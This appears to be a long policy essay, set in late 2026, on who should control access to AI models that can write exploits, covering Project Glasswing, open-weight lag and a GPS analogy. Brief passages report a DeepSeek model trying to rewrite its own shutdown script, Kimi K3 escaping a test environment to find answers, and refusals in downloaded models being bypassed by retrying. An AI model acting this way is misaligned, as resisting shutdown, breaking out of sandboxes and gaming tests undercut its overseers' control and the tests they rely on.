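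Commerce's terms for lifting the controls support this argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access, dedicated staff and significant computing power. In August, a source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

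The administration can answer that Anthropic and OpenAI were not legally bound to accept the restrictions, which lasted only weeks. Both companies also wanted some government involvement, though they objected to a permanent system of unwritten, case-by-case approval. Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, because no single lab should make such decisions alone.

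Just Security's essay on the order is less charitable to the companies. It argues that a partnership with the White House lets leading developers borrow the state's authority and keep out competitors, so informal dealmaking may suit them better than a law would. The companies have publicly asked for legislation, but this counts only somewhat against the essay's view, since large firms can usually afford to comply with rules that small ones can't.

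### Are model weights speech?

The US First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. If model weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be hard to defend.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argued that model weights are mostly not protected speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare argued instead that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it granted that this is contestable and that governments can still regulate AI systems.

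Lower courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers computer code, and *Petition and Appendix* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the question.

This dispute matters most for developers who want to publish weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private, so for Fable and GPT-5.6 it matters more whether the law protects the answers people receive. Legion argued that a model's output is the kind of informational material that American sanctions law exempts from control. Even if Legion is right, Anthropic can turn a customer away, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies.

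### Comparing the possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | What it may gain | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about the model, less about hostile states | Sales, influence over customers, a lead over rivals | Customers, investors, regulators |
| President and agencies | Secret intelligence, and whatever developers let them test | Security, and favours to give or withhold | Courts, Congress and voters, if they can see the decision |
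| Congress | Little about any one model | Votes and donations | Voters and courts |
| Independent body | Whatever the law makes developers show it | Fees or funding | Whoever appoints and pays it |

Developers have the knowledge to decide who gets the strongest models, but they are the least accountable to the people they turn away. A small security firm that Anthropic left out of Glasswing in April could do little more than complain or buy from OpenAI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticizes both Anthropic's restrictions and the government's for concentrating control of AI in a few powerful companies.

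Government agencies can compare unreleased models from several developers with what intelligence services and police know about attackers. In June, however, the decisive information came from Amazon. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department banned a model, and within weeks the department's own testing centre praised the model's original safeguards.

The executive also has the most opportunity to abuse the power. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, though a secret list of partners could hide it.

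Courts can correct some abuses, including lasting bans, but a ruling that takes six months will rarely come in time to save a product launch. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government's supply-chain measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public (2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record behind them "slim". Lin had blocked some of the measures much earlier in the case, but the final ruling took about six months, and a related case was still pending. Fable 5, by comparison, was offline for less than three weeks, and Anthropic replaced it with a better model in September.

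Congress is too slow to judge models one at a time, and its members lack the expertise. It is better suited to setting the threshold, because it has to do so in public and can bind every developer to the same rule. It could also give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review, as the Center for American Progress proposes.

An independent body could separate measuring the danger from deciding what to do about it. Dario Amodei called for something similar, mandatory outside testing, shortly before the June letter. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) dates his call to two days before the shutdown. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Assessors would need a legal right to see unreleased models.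 Developers should not be able to choose which assessors they pay, because an assessor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including Anthropic, to document what their models can do and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious threats to public health or security. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is public, unlike the American one. But it measures the computing used to train a model, and as methods improve, a developer can build a dangerous hacking model with less.

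The Act also allows the European Commission to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, so the EU has a legal basis for the kind of decision that Washington made by letter. But the Act doesn't specify which customers should get the strongest version. A European bank that wants Mythos still has to satisfy Anthropic and possibly the American government.

The EU's AI Act covers AI that companies sell to ordinary people and businesses, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service can therefore use a system only for those purposes without meeting the Act's requirements, although other laws may still bind it.

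European rules also have no power over an American decision to switch a model off. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, said the June shutdown came without warning, angered Europeans and hurt people defending computer networks. Anthropic's European customers lost Fable because of a letter from a government they couldn't vote for. The letter was about a bypass that, based on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

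## Can public access wait until protections are in place?

Limits on individuals could be temporary. A developer or government could hold back a dangerous capability, such as writing exploits, until specific protections exist, then release it to everyone. People who favour this approach accept that the public will eventually get the capability, and want time to prepare.

Whether public access can wait for a protection depends on how long it takes to put in place. Companies can often repair software on their own servers within weeks. Replacing insecure devices, or screening every order for synthetic DNA, takes years, and by then somebody else may have made the capability public.

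### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, worked out much of the reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It was a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advises states to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Toner agrees that such people could cause a catastrophe, but thinks that trying to keep the AI from them indefinitely would fail and would damage everyone's freedom.

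Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a laptop with a good gaming chip in a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first have to watch only a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

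An adaptation buffer is the period between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a while, and researchers can predict dangerous ones sooner, for example with uplift trials, so that work on defences starts earlier. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens had already begun. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests this judgement was a little early, which is a safer mistake than being late.

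A buffer ends when equivalent models spread, whether or not anyone is ready. Toner doesn't say that public access should wait until the defences are finished. A developer could go further and promise to hold a capability back until protections exist, but that promise wouldn't bind other developers.

A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They divide protections into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against ransomware in a hospital, for example, police can arrest the gangs (avoidance), technicians can repair the software (defence), and the hospital can keep offline backups to recover quickly (remedy). These take very different amounts of time. A hospital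 can set up backups long before technicians can fix all its software, so even a short buffer may be long enough to put a remedy in place.

### Will the defences be ready in time?

Let *s* be the time that passes between a capability first existing and defenders starting work, *D* the time they then need, and *L* the time until somebody else makes the capability public. Waiting succeeds if

s + D < L

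Suppose anyone can download an equally capable model 12 months after a capability first appears. The actual delay differs between fields, so 36 months is also worth trying.

A bank whose website runs on servers it controls might need three months to protect it: a month to find the flaws, a month to check them, two weeks to write the repairs, and two weeks to test and install them. If the developer tells nobody about the dangerous capability for the first ten months of a twelve-month buffer, the bank finishes a month too late. Keeping the capability secret from defenders therefore uses up the time they have to prepare.

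Suppose ten million old home routers can't receive updates. If each lasts ten years, owners will replace about a million in the first year. With a subsidy that tripled that rate, they would replace three million a year and finish in 40 months.

If a legislature needed 15 months to pass a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders, and the companies and their inspectors needed another year to put it into practice, screening would be in place after 27 months.

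| Protection | Time needed | If others publish after 12 months | If others publish after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bank's website | 3 months | Ready | Ready |
| Replacing ten million routers | 40 months | 30% replaced | 90% replaced |
| Screening all DNA orders | 27 months | Not ready | Ready |

Some protections help more than others when they are only partly in place. Each new router protects one household, even if the neighbours keep their old ones. But if 95 of 100 DNA companies screen their orders, an attacker can still go to one of the other five. Partial screening helps some, because the attacker has to know which five, but much of the benefit comes only when the last few companies join.

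*L* can also shrink without warning. Toner points out that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody can withdraw those models, so the buffer would end the day the technique became known.

### What Glasswing repaired in 63 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, on 9 June. The partners in Project Glasswing had the 63 days in between to use Mythos Preview on their own software.

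The big companies found many flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla resembles the bank in the example because it writes its own code and can send users the update.

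Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, relayed totals of 1,596 reported and 97 patched for flaws of every severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

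Anthropic had some reasonable excuses for the low number of repairs. People who find a flaw conventionally keep it secret for 90 days so that maintainers can fix it, and most of that time remained. A flaw reported on 7 April still had 27 days left when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic also probably missed some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. But it admitted that the low number also reflected a problem, since it was adding work to an overloaded system.

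Outsiders could check very little of this. Around the day of Fable's release, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws had shown the same 27 repairs since the ledger launched almost three weeks earlier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) said there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but it meant the public had to rely on the company's own account of how the work was going.

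The release didn't depend on these repairs. In May, Anthropic wrote that it would make Mythos-class models public once it had developed much stronger safeguards, and in June it announced that the safeguards were robust enough. In tests where nobody tried to bypass them, Fable's classifiers kept the model from making any progress on hacking tasks. So Anthropic gave the public the model but continued to withhold the dangerous capability, and the 63 days were the time it took to build a filter.

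### The repairs since June

The backlog has grown since then. The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) counts reports and repairs gives these figures for open-source software:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Still open, as far as Anthropic knows | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Anthropic's models had also produced about 31,600 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed.

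The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without the usual outside check. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports. They had confirmed six as minor flaws and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. False reports take up time that volunteers could have spent on real flaws.

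VulnCheck also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in early September. The dashboard showed 629, but Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, in batches, which may explain part of the difference. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of what Anthropic reported.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but many of those devices will need an update from their manufacturer, and somebody will have to install it.

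VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with discovering and found that attackers had so far exploited two. It took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that holding back the model worked, or that criminals had easier targets. The count leaves out flaws that Anthropic hasn't published, which defenders have had the least chance to fix.

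The Glasswing partners found far more flaws in their own systems. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. By October, the partners and Anthropic's own open-source scans had together found more than 33,000 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But these are counts of discovered flaws, and a company is safer only once it starts fixing them.

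### Who has to build the protections?

Toner listed examples of protections for hacking and biology, but warned that experts in those fields should choose the real ones. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) makes a similar case for defensive AI. It proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like, so that they can quickly flag phishing emails, card fraud or dangerous DNA designs.

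| Danger | Protection | Who has to build it | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Repairs to open-source software | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched by November 2026 |
| Hacking | Repairs to companies' own software | The companies | At least 129,000 flaws found by July 2026, with repairs under way |
| Hacking | Security training and recovery plans for utilities and hospitals | Operators and governments | A June 2026 order told US officials to help small operators get defensive AI |
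| Biology | Screening of DNA orders | DNA companies and legislators | Some companies screen, and US rules have been under revision since 2025 |
| Biology | Broad vaccines and antivirals | Drug companies and public funders | A universal flu vaccine is still in development |
| Biology | Stockpiles of protective equipment, and disease monitoring | Governments | Both exist, but would have to grow |
| Fraud | Detection of suspicious payments and messages | Banks, phone companies and email providers | Already in use, and improving with AI |

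Fraud protection is probably the furthest along, because banks lose money whenever it fails. At one bank in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank that adopts a tool like this protects its own customers without waiting for a law or for other banks.

DNA screening has the opposite problem. A company that screens carefully pays for the checks and may lose customers to one that doesn't, while everyone shares the benefit, so governments have to require it. The Biden administration first tied federal research money to screening, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Political delays alone can last longer than a one-year buffer.

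AI companies control almost none of these protections, though they can pay for some of them. Besides its $35 million fund, which consists of credits for using Claude, Anthropic says it has given $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. But a developer that promises to wait for DNA screening would depend on legislators, who have not promised to act.

### GPS and the blurred signal

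The United States once deliberately gave the public a worse version of a powerful technology, and later stopped. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver work out its position from satellite signals. From March 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites sent slightly wrong information about the time and their orbits. Military receivers could remove the errors with a secret code, but civilian receivers could be off by about 100 metres, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. A navigation system could show a car a block or two from the street it was on.

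Within months, the policy caused problems for the military itself. In September 1990, before the Gulf War, the government switched the errors off because too few American troops had military receivers. It switched them back on the following July.

Civilians also found a way round the deliberate errors in GPS. A station that knows its exact position can compare it with its GPS reading and broadcast the difference, which nearby receivers use to correct their own readings. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) found that commercial and government services of this kind already gave accuracy close to one metre in most populated parts of the world. The US Coast Guard was planning such a network, which would correct errors that another part of the government was adding on purpose. An enemy able to build a guided missile could easily build or buy a correction station.

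The National Research Council's study recommended turning off the errors in the civilian signal immediately, keeping the ability to restore them for only three years. The council wanted the military to jam the civilian signal where it was fighting, while American forces used a separate encrypted signal. Jamming would also defeat correction stations, which are useless without a signal to correct.

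The government took longer. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) set out a plan to end the errors within a decade, leaving its forces time to prepare, with the president reviewing the matter every year from 2000. By 2000 the Defense Department had shown that it could block GPS in a single region. In a memo published by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), two of President Clinton's advisers passed on the defence secretary's view that the errors had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the benefits of a better civilian signal. They also hoped that a better signal would discourage Europe from building a rival system, Galileo, but Europe later built it.

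Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) announced on 1 May that the United States would stop adding errors to civilian GPS signals, and civilian receivers became up to ten times as accurate overnight. The satellites could still add errors, but in 2007 the government decided to buy new ones without that ability. According to the official history, *Selective Availability*, this made the 2000 decision permanent.

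Two developments ended the restriction. The military gained a protection it could apply to particular places and times, and outsiders began supplying the accuracy that the government withheld. Similarly, a company that hosts an AI model can close an attacker's account without cutting off other users, and an outside developer can release a model that does what the company's model refuses to do. The comparison fails once people have downloaded that model, because nobody can then block its use the way a military can jam a signal. An attacker who has a precise position also still needs a missile, whereas an AI model that writes a working exploit has supplied the weapon.

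### Learning by using

The main objection to waiting is that people learn to cope with a technology by using it. If so, a delay postpones the learning as well as the danger, and the public is no better prepared when access comes.

Glasswing gives this objection some support. Before April, software security improved only as fast as people could find flaws. Afterwards, there were too few people to check and repair them, and the severity of this shortage became clear only when the model was used. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, compared with the 97 open-source repairs that Anthropic's own scans had led to by then. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers. So giving many people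 a fairly good model may lead to more repairs than giving the best one to a few.

Restrictions also take a lot of effort to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives the example of nuclear weapons, which states have needed inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation to control. Those states could focus on enriched uranium, a scarce material that bombs need, but people can copy an AI model without any scarce material. Synthetic DNA is more like uranium in being a material that governments can control, which is one reason to screen DNA orders whether or not access to AI is restricted.

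But learning through use works only if people survive the mistakes. Banks see fraud every day and can adjust their checks after each loss, but a city can't learn about engineered pandemics this way. Learning also doesn't require everyone to take part, since about 50 organisations were enough to reveal the shortage of people to write repairs. A developer can also give the public practice with most of a model while holding back a few capabilities, as Anthropic did with Fable.

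The objection to delaying public access is therefore strong for AI that might help with scams, fairly strong for ordinary hacking, and weak for pathogens. The case for waiting is best for pathogens, but protections against them are among the slowest to build, so that delay is also the most likely to end too soon.

### When does a delay end?

Exploit writing is still largely unavailable to individuals eight months after Mythos Preview appeared. In a test that Anthropic published with Opus 5.5 in October, reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks at the first message for unverified users. At Defense Access, the only level open to individuals, they blocked 46. At Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic has tied wider access to better safeguards and vetting, not to a specific number of repairs.

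A restriction like this can easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A developer that releases a capability can be blamed if an attack follows, but if it never releases the capability, the security researcher who would have used it to protect a small charity can't prove what was lost. Organisations that already have access also have a reason to favour delay, because they lose an advantage when everyone else gets it.

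If the public has to wait for a condition as vague as "software is secure", it will wait forever, because each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's models added 11,813 possible flaws to the company's list. The condition should specify a fixed capability and a fixed list of repairs. For example, individuals could get AI that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview once maintainers had patched 90% of the confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic reported before July 2026.

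The delay should also end if an equally capable model becomes available to download, even if the repairs are unfinished. From then on, attackers can use the downloaded model, and the restriction mostly affects people who would rather use a monitored one. GPS had reached roughly this point by 1995, when anyone who needed an accurate position could use a correction service, but the US government kept adding errors to the civilian signal for another five years.

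A deadline would push whoever is building the protections to finish them, but automatic release could be disastrous if the capability concerned pathogens and the defences weren't ready. Somebody would need the power to extend the delay, and should have to justify each extension publicly. The GPS policy required American presidents to decide every year, starting in 2000, whether to keep the errors. Clinton ended them at the first review, six years before the deadline.

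## Do rival states and open-weight models defeat limits on individuals?

Rival states and open-weight models put a time limit on most restrictions on individuals' use of AI, but don't make them useless from the start. A restriction lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, which now takes roughly half a year for hacking.

Competition between states weakens limits on individuals in two ways. Chinese developers publish strong models, so an American can download abilities that Anthropic or OpenAI withholds. Governments are also reluctant to restrict anything, because they fear losing growth and foreign customers if they restrict their own public. But competition also widens the access gap, because armies and intelligence services want better AI than anybody else has.

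### How far behind are downloadable models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model's weights came out with the release date of the first publicly sold closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that had the same score on a general index. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

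American companies publish weights too. On 1 December, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which equalled the score Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier on an index of general ability. A report by Amazon's researchers had led the government to shut down Fable 5 in June. The index is a poor measure of hacking ability, so Ergo may be much less useful to an attacker than Fable 5.

The two best estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking come from AISI and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it, but it was nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to plan a long attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight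 models* gives the result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| What the estimate covers | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 175 days at release |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
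| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Frontier ability on a home computer | Epoch AI, August 2025 | A year or less |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

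All these estimates also measure the lag from when a closed model goes on sale, though its developer usually had the ability earlier. Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April 2026. With a lag of six or seven months, an open-weight model that matched it at hacking would have arrived in October or November. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed models.

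Six months is long enough for the bank in the earlier example to repair its website, which took three months, but far too short for a DNA screening law that takes 27. None of these estimates covers biology, where the lag could be quite different.

Someone who can download a large model may still be unable to run it at home. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 44 of the largest gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI's estimate of a year or less is for smaller models that fit on one such card. If that trend continues, a good gaming computer could match Mythos Preview's general ability by about April 2027.

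Few attackers would need to wait for that, because they can pay to run open-weight models on someone else's hardware. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, versus $85 with the closed models in the comparison. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser, which reveal where the flaws are, into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each before users received the updates. For days after a fix becomes public, attackers could use such exploits against people who have not yet installed it.

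### How distillation shortens the lag

Frontier developers spend heavily to work out how to get good answers from a model. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a rival skip part of that work. In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht estimates that companies such as DeepSeek are six to nine months behind the frontier and cites reports that distillation contributes to their success.

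The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. The news site The Decoder pointed out that this would explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly on advanced hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests to Fable, so anyone copying the model would collect very few examples of that skill. If this explanation is right, blocking a subject for ordinary users also slows its spread to open-weight models.

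But the slowdown didn't last long. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, about three months later, solved 81%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. A model that becomes good at software this way can probably learn a lot about breaking it without copying anyone's exploits.

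Keeping a model entirely private protects it better, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. This gives developers a commercial reason for an access gap. Leicht argues that a company can't recover the cost of its research if rivals copy the result within six months, and expects stricter identity checks and narrower access for ordinary customers. Individuals would then have weaker AI because competitors might copy the strong version, even if no individual had ever misused it.

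### What happens to safeguards after a download

A downloaded model still has the training that makes it decline harmful requests, but lacks the filters and account checks of a hosted one. AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point.

In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but trying again was enough to get past the refusal. According to the trade site TechInformed, British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking either.

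A downloaded model can also behave worse than the hosted version because it runs without the provider's filters. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Two states deciding whether to publish

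Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to let their developers publish the weights of a model with some dangerous ability. Published weights cross borders, so if either state allows publication, both suffer harm *h* from misuse. If only one allows it, that state also gains customers and growth worth *m*, and the other loses the same amount. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage over the other.

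The table gives A's payoff first and then B's. The numbers are invented. In both examples *m* is 2, while *h* is 1 for an ability that helps with scams and 10 for one that helps with pathogens.

| Choices | In general | Scams | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A publishes, B restricts | *m* − *h*, −*m* − *h* | 1, −3 | −8, −12 |
| A restricts, B publishes | −*m* − *h*, *m* − *h* | −3, 1 | −12, −8 |
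| Both publish | −*h*, −*h* | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B is going to publish whatever happens, A's restraint is worthless. A suffers the full harm anyway and loses the market too.

If B restricts, A's best choice depends on the danger. With scams, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by restricting, so it publishes. B reasons the same way, so both publish and get −1, although both would prefer a joint limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise won't solve it, because each state gains by breaking it. They would need penalties large enough to cancel that gain.

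With pathogens, A would get −8 by publishing alone, so it has no reason to cheat on a joint limit. It would publish only if it expected B to publish too. So the two states mainly need to convince each other that they will keep to the limit, which is much easier than changing what each wants.

The argument that a state can't restrict its public's access to AI because a rival won't restrict its own public's is stronger for scams than for pathogens. People who make this argument tend not to distinguish between the two.

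Open-weight models also do good. If a model helped each state's public more than it harmed them, *h* would be negative and neither state should want a limit. Most AI capabilities probably do help the public more than they harm it.

#### When one state is ahead

The table assumes that both states can publish on the same day. If A is six months ahead, B has nothing equivalent to publish yet, so A's restraint delays the harm by six months even if B would never agree to a limit. Defenders can use that time as an adaptation buffer. If they need ten months to prepare, A's restraint cuts the dangerous period from ten months to four.

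In general, if B is *L* months behind A and defences take *D* months to put in place, A's restraint prevents harm for *L* or *D* months, whichever is shorter. The restraint is worthwhile if that harm is greater than the business A loses while it waits. Once B publishes, A's limit mostly just loses it business. It still prevents a little harm, because some would-be attackers will use whatever hosted product is most convenient, as the criminals who used Claude Code did.

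How much A loses by restraint depends on how much it restricts. If a developer holds back a whole model, its customers will look for another supplier, but few will leave just because a model won't write exploits. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability and still reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. A narrow limit makes *m* small, and the smaller *m* is, the more dangers both states would voluntarily keep to a joint limit on.

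#### What the two governments seem to believe

American critics of restriction mainly warn of lost business. On 30 June Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the government's new limits could slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. An essay in Just Security argued that ending open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would push the world's universities, start-ups and poorer governments towards Chinese models. But an essay in Lawfare called it a fallacy to argue that the United States can't regulate AI because China won't.

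China's choices so far are consistent with a state that gains a lot from publishing open-weight models and expects little harm from it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists the gains. Publishing wins Chinese start-ups attention, investment and talent. It also sends business to Chinese cloud companies and undercuts expensive American models. Chinese developers are short of chips too, and customers who run a model themselves don't use the developer's chips.

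As for harm, Webster doubts that Beijing is worried about dissidents with open-weight models. Dissidents there have to pass several identity checks to reach a large audience online, so the authorities could probably trace them. Webster thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are more likely to change the government's mind, but that had not happened as of August, when Chinese models were still well behind at hacking. As models improve, *h* rises for China too, so a joint limit may become easier to agree on.

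### Signs of restraint in China

Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
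| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot's cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro fails and kept it from setting a new record, but that doesn't mean the public is safer than before. Attackers could already download V4.1-Flash, so the cuts kept less than five percentage points of extra ability from them. The released model is also far better at hacking than the one Moonshot published in the summer, and anybody with enough computing power can try to train the missing skill back in.

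Moonshot may have had other motives. In July the White House accused it of using banned American chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look for the answers online. Both gave the company good reason to look careful. The example still shows that a developer can partly remove an ability before publishing a model, with little apparent harm to the rest of the model.

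DeepSeek went further on paper. On 3 December it published a policy under which hosting a model and releasing its weights need separate approval. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how the company sorts models into three levels in each area of risk, including hacking and biology:

- **L1:** weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety tests.
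- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the closed frontier. It needs further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** level with the closed frontier or ahead of it. The committee can approve it only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek tests the models without the filters it uses on its servers, which is the right test for weights that strangers will run. The weak point is L1, because if one careless company publishes a dangerous model, everyone else's slightly weaker model drops to the easiest level. That makes sense for any single release, since attackers gain little from a second model of the same kind, but it lets the least cautious developer set the standard. The policy is also voluntary, and the committee's members come largely from DeepSeek's management and staff.

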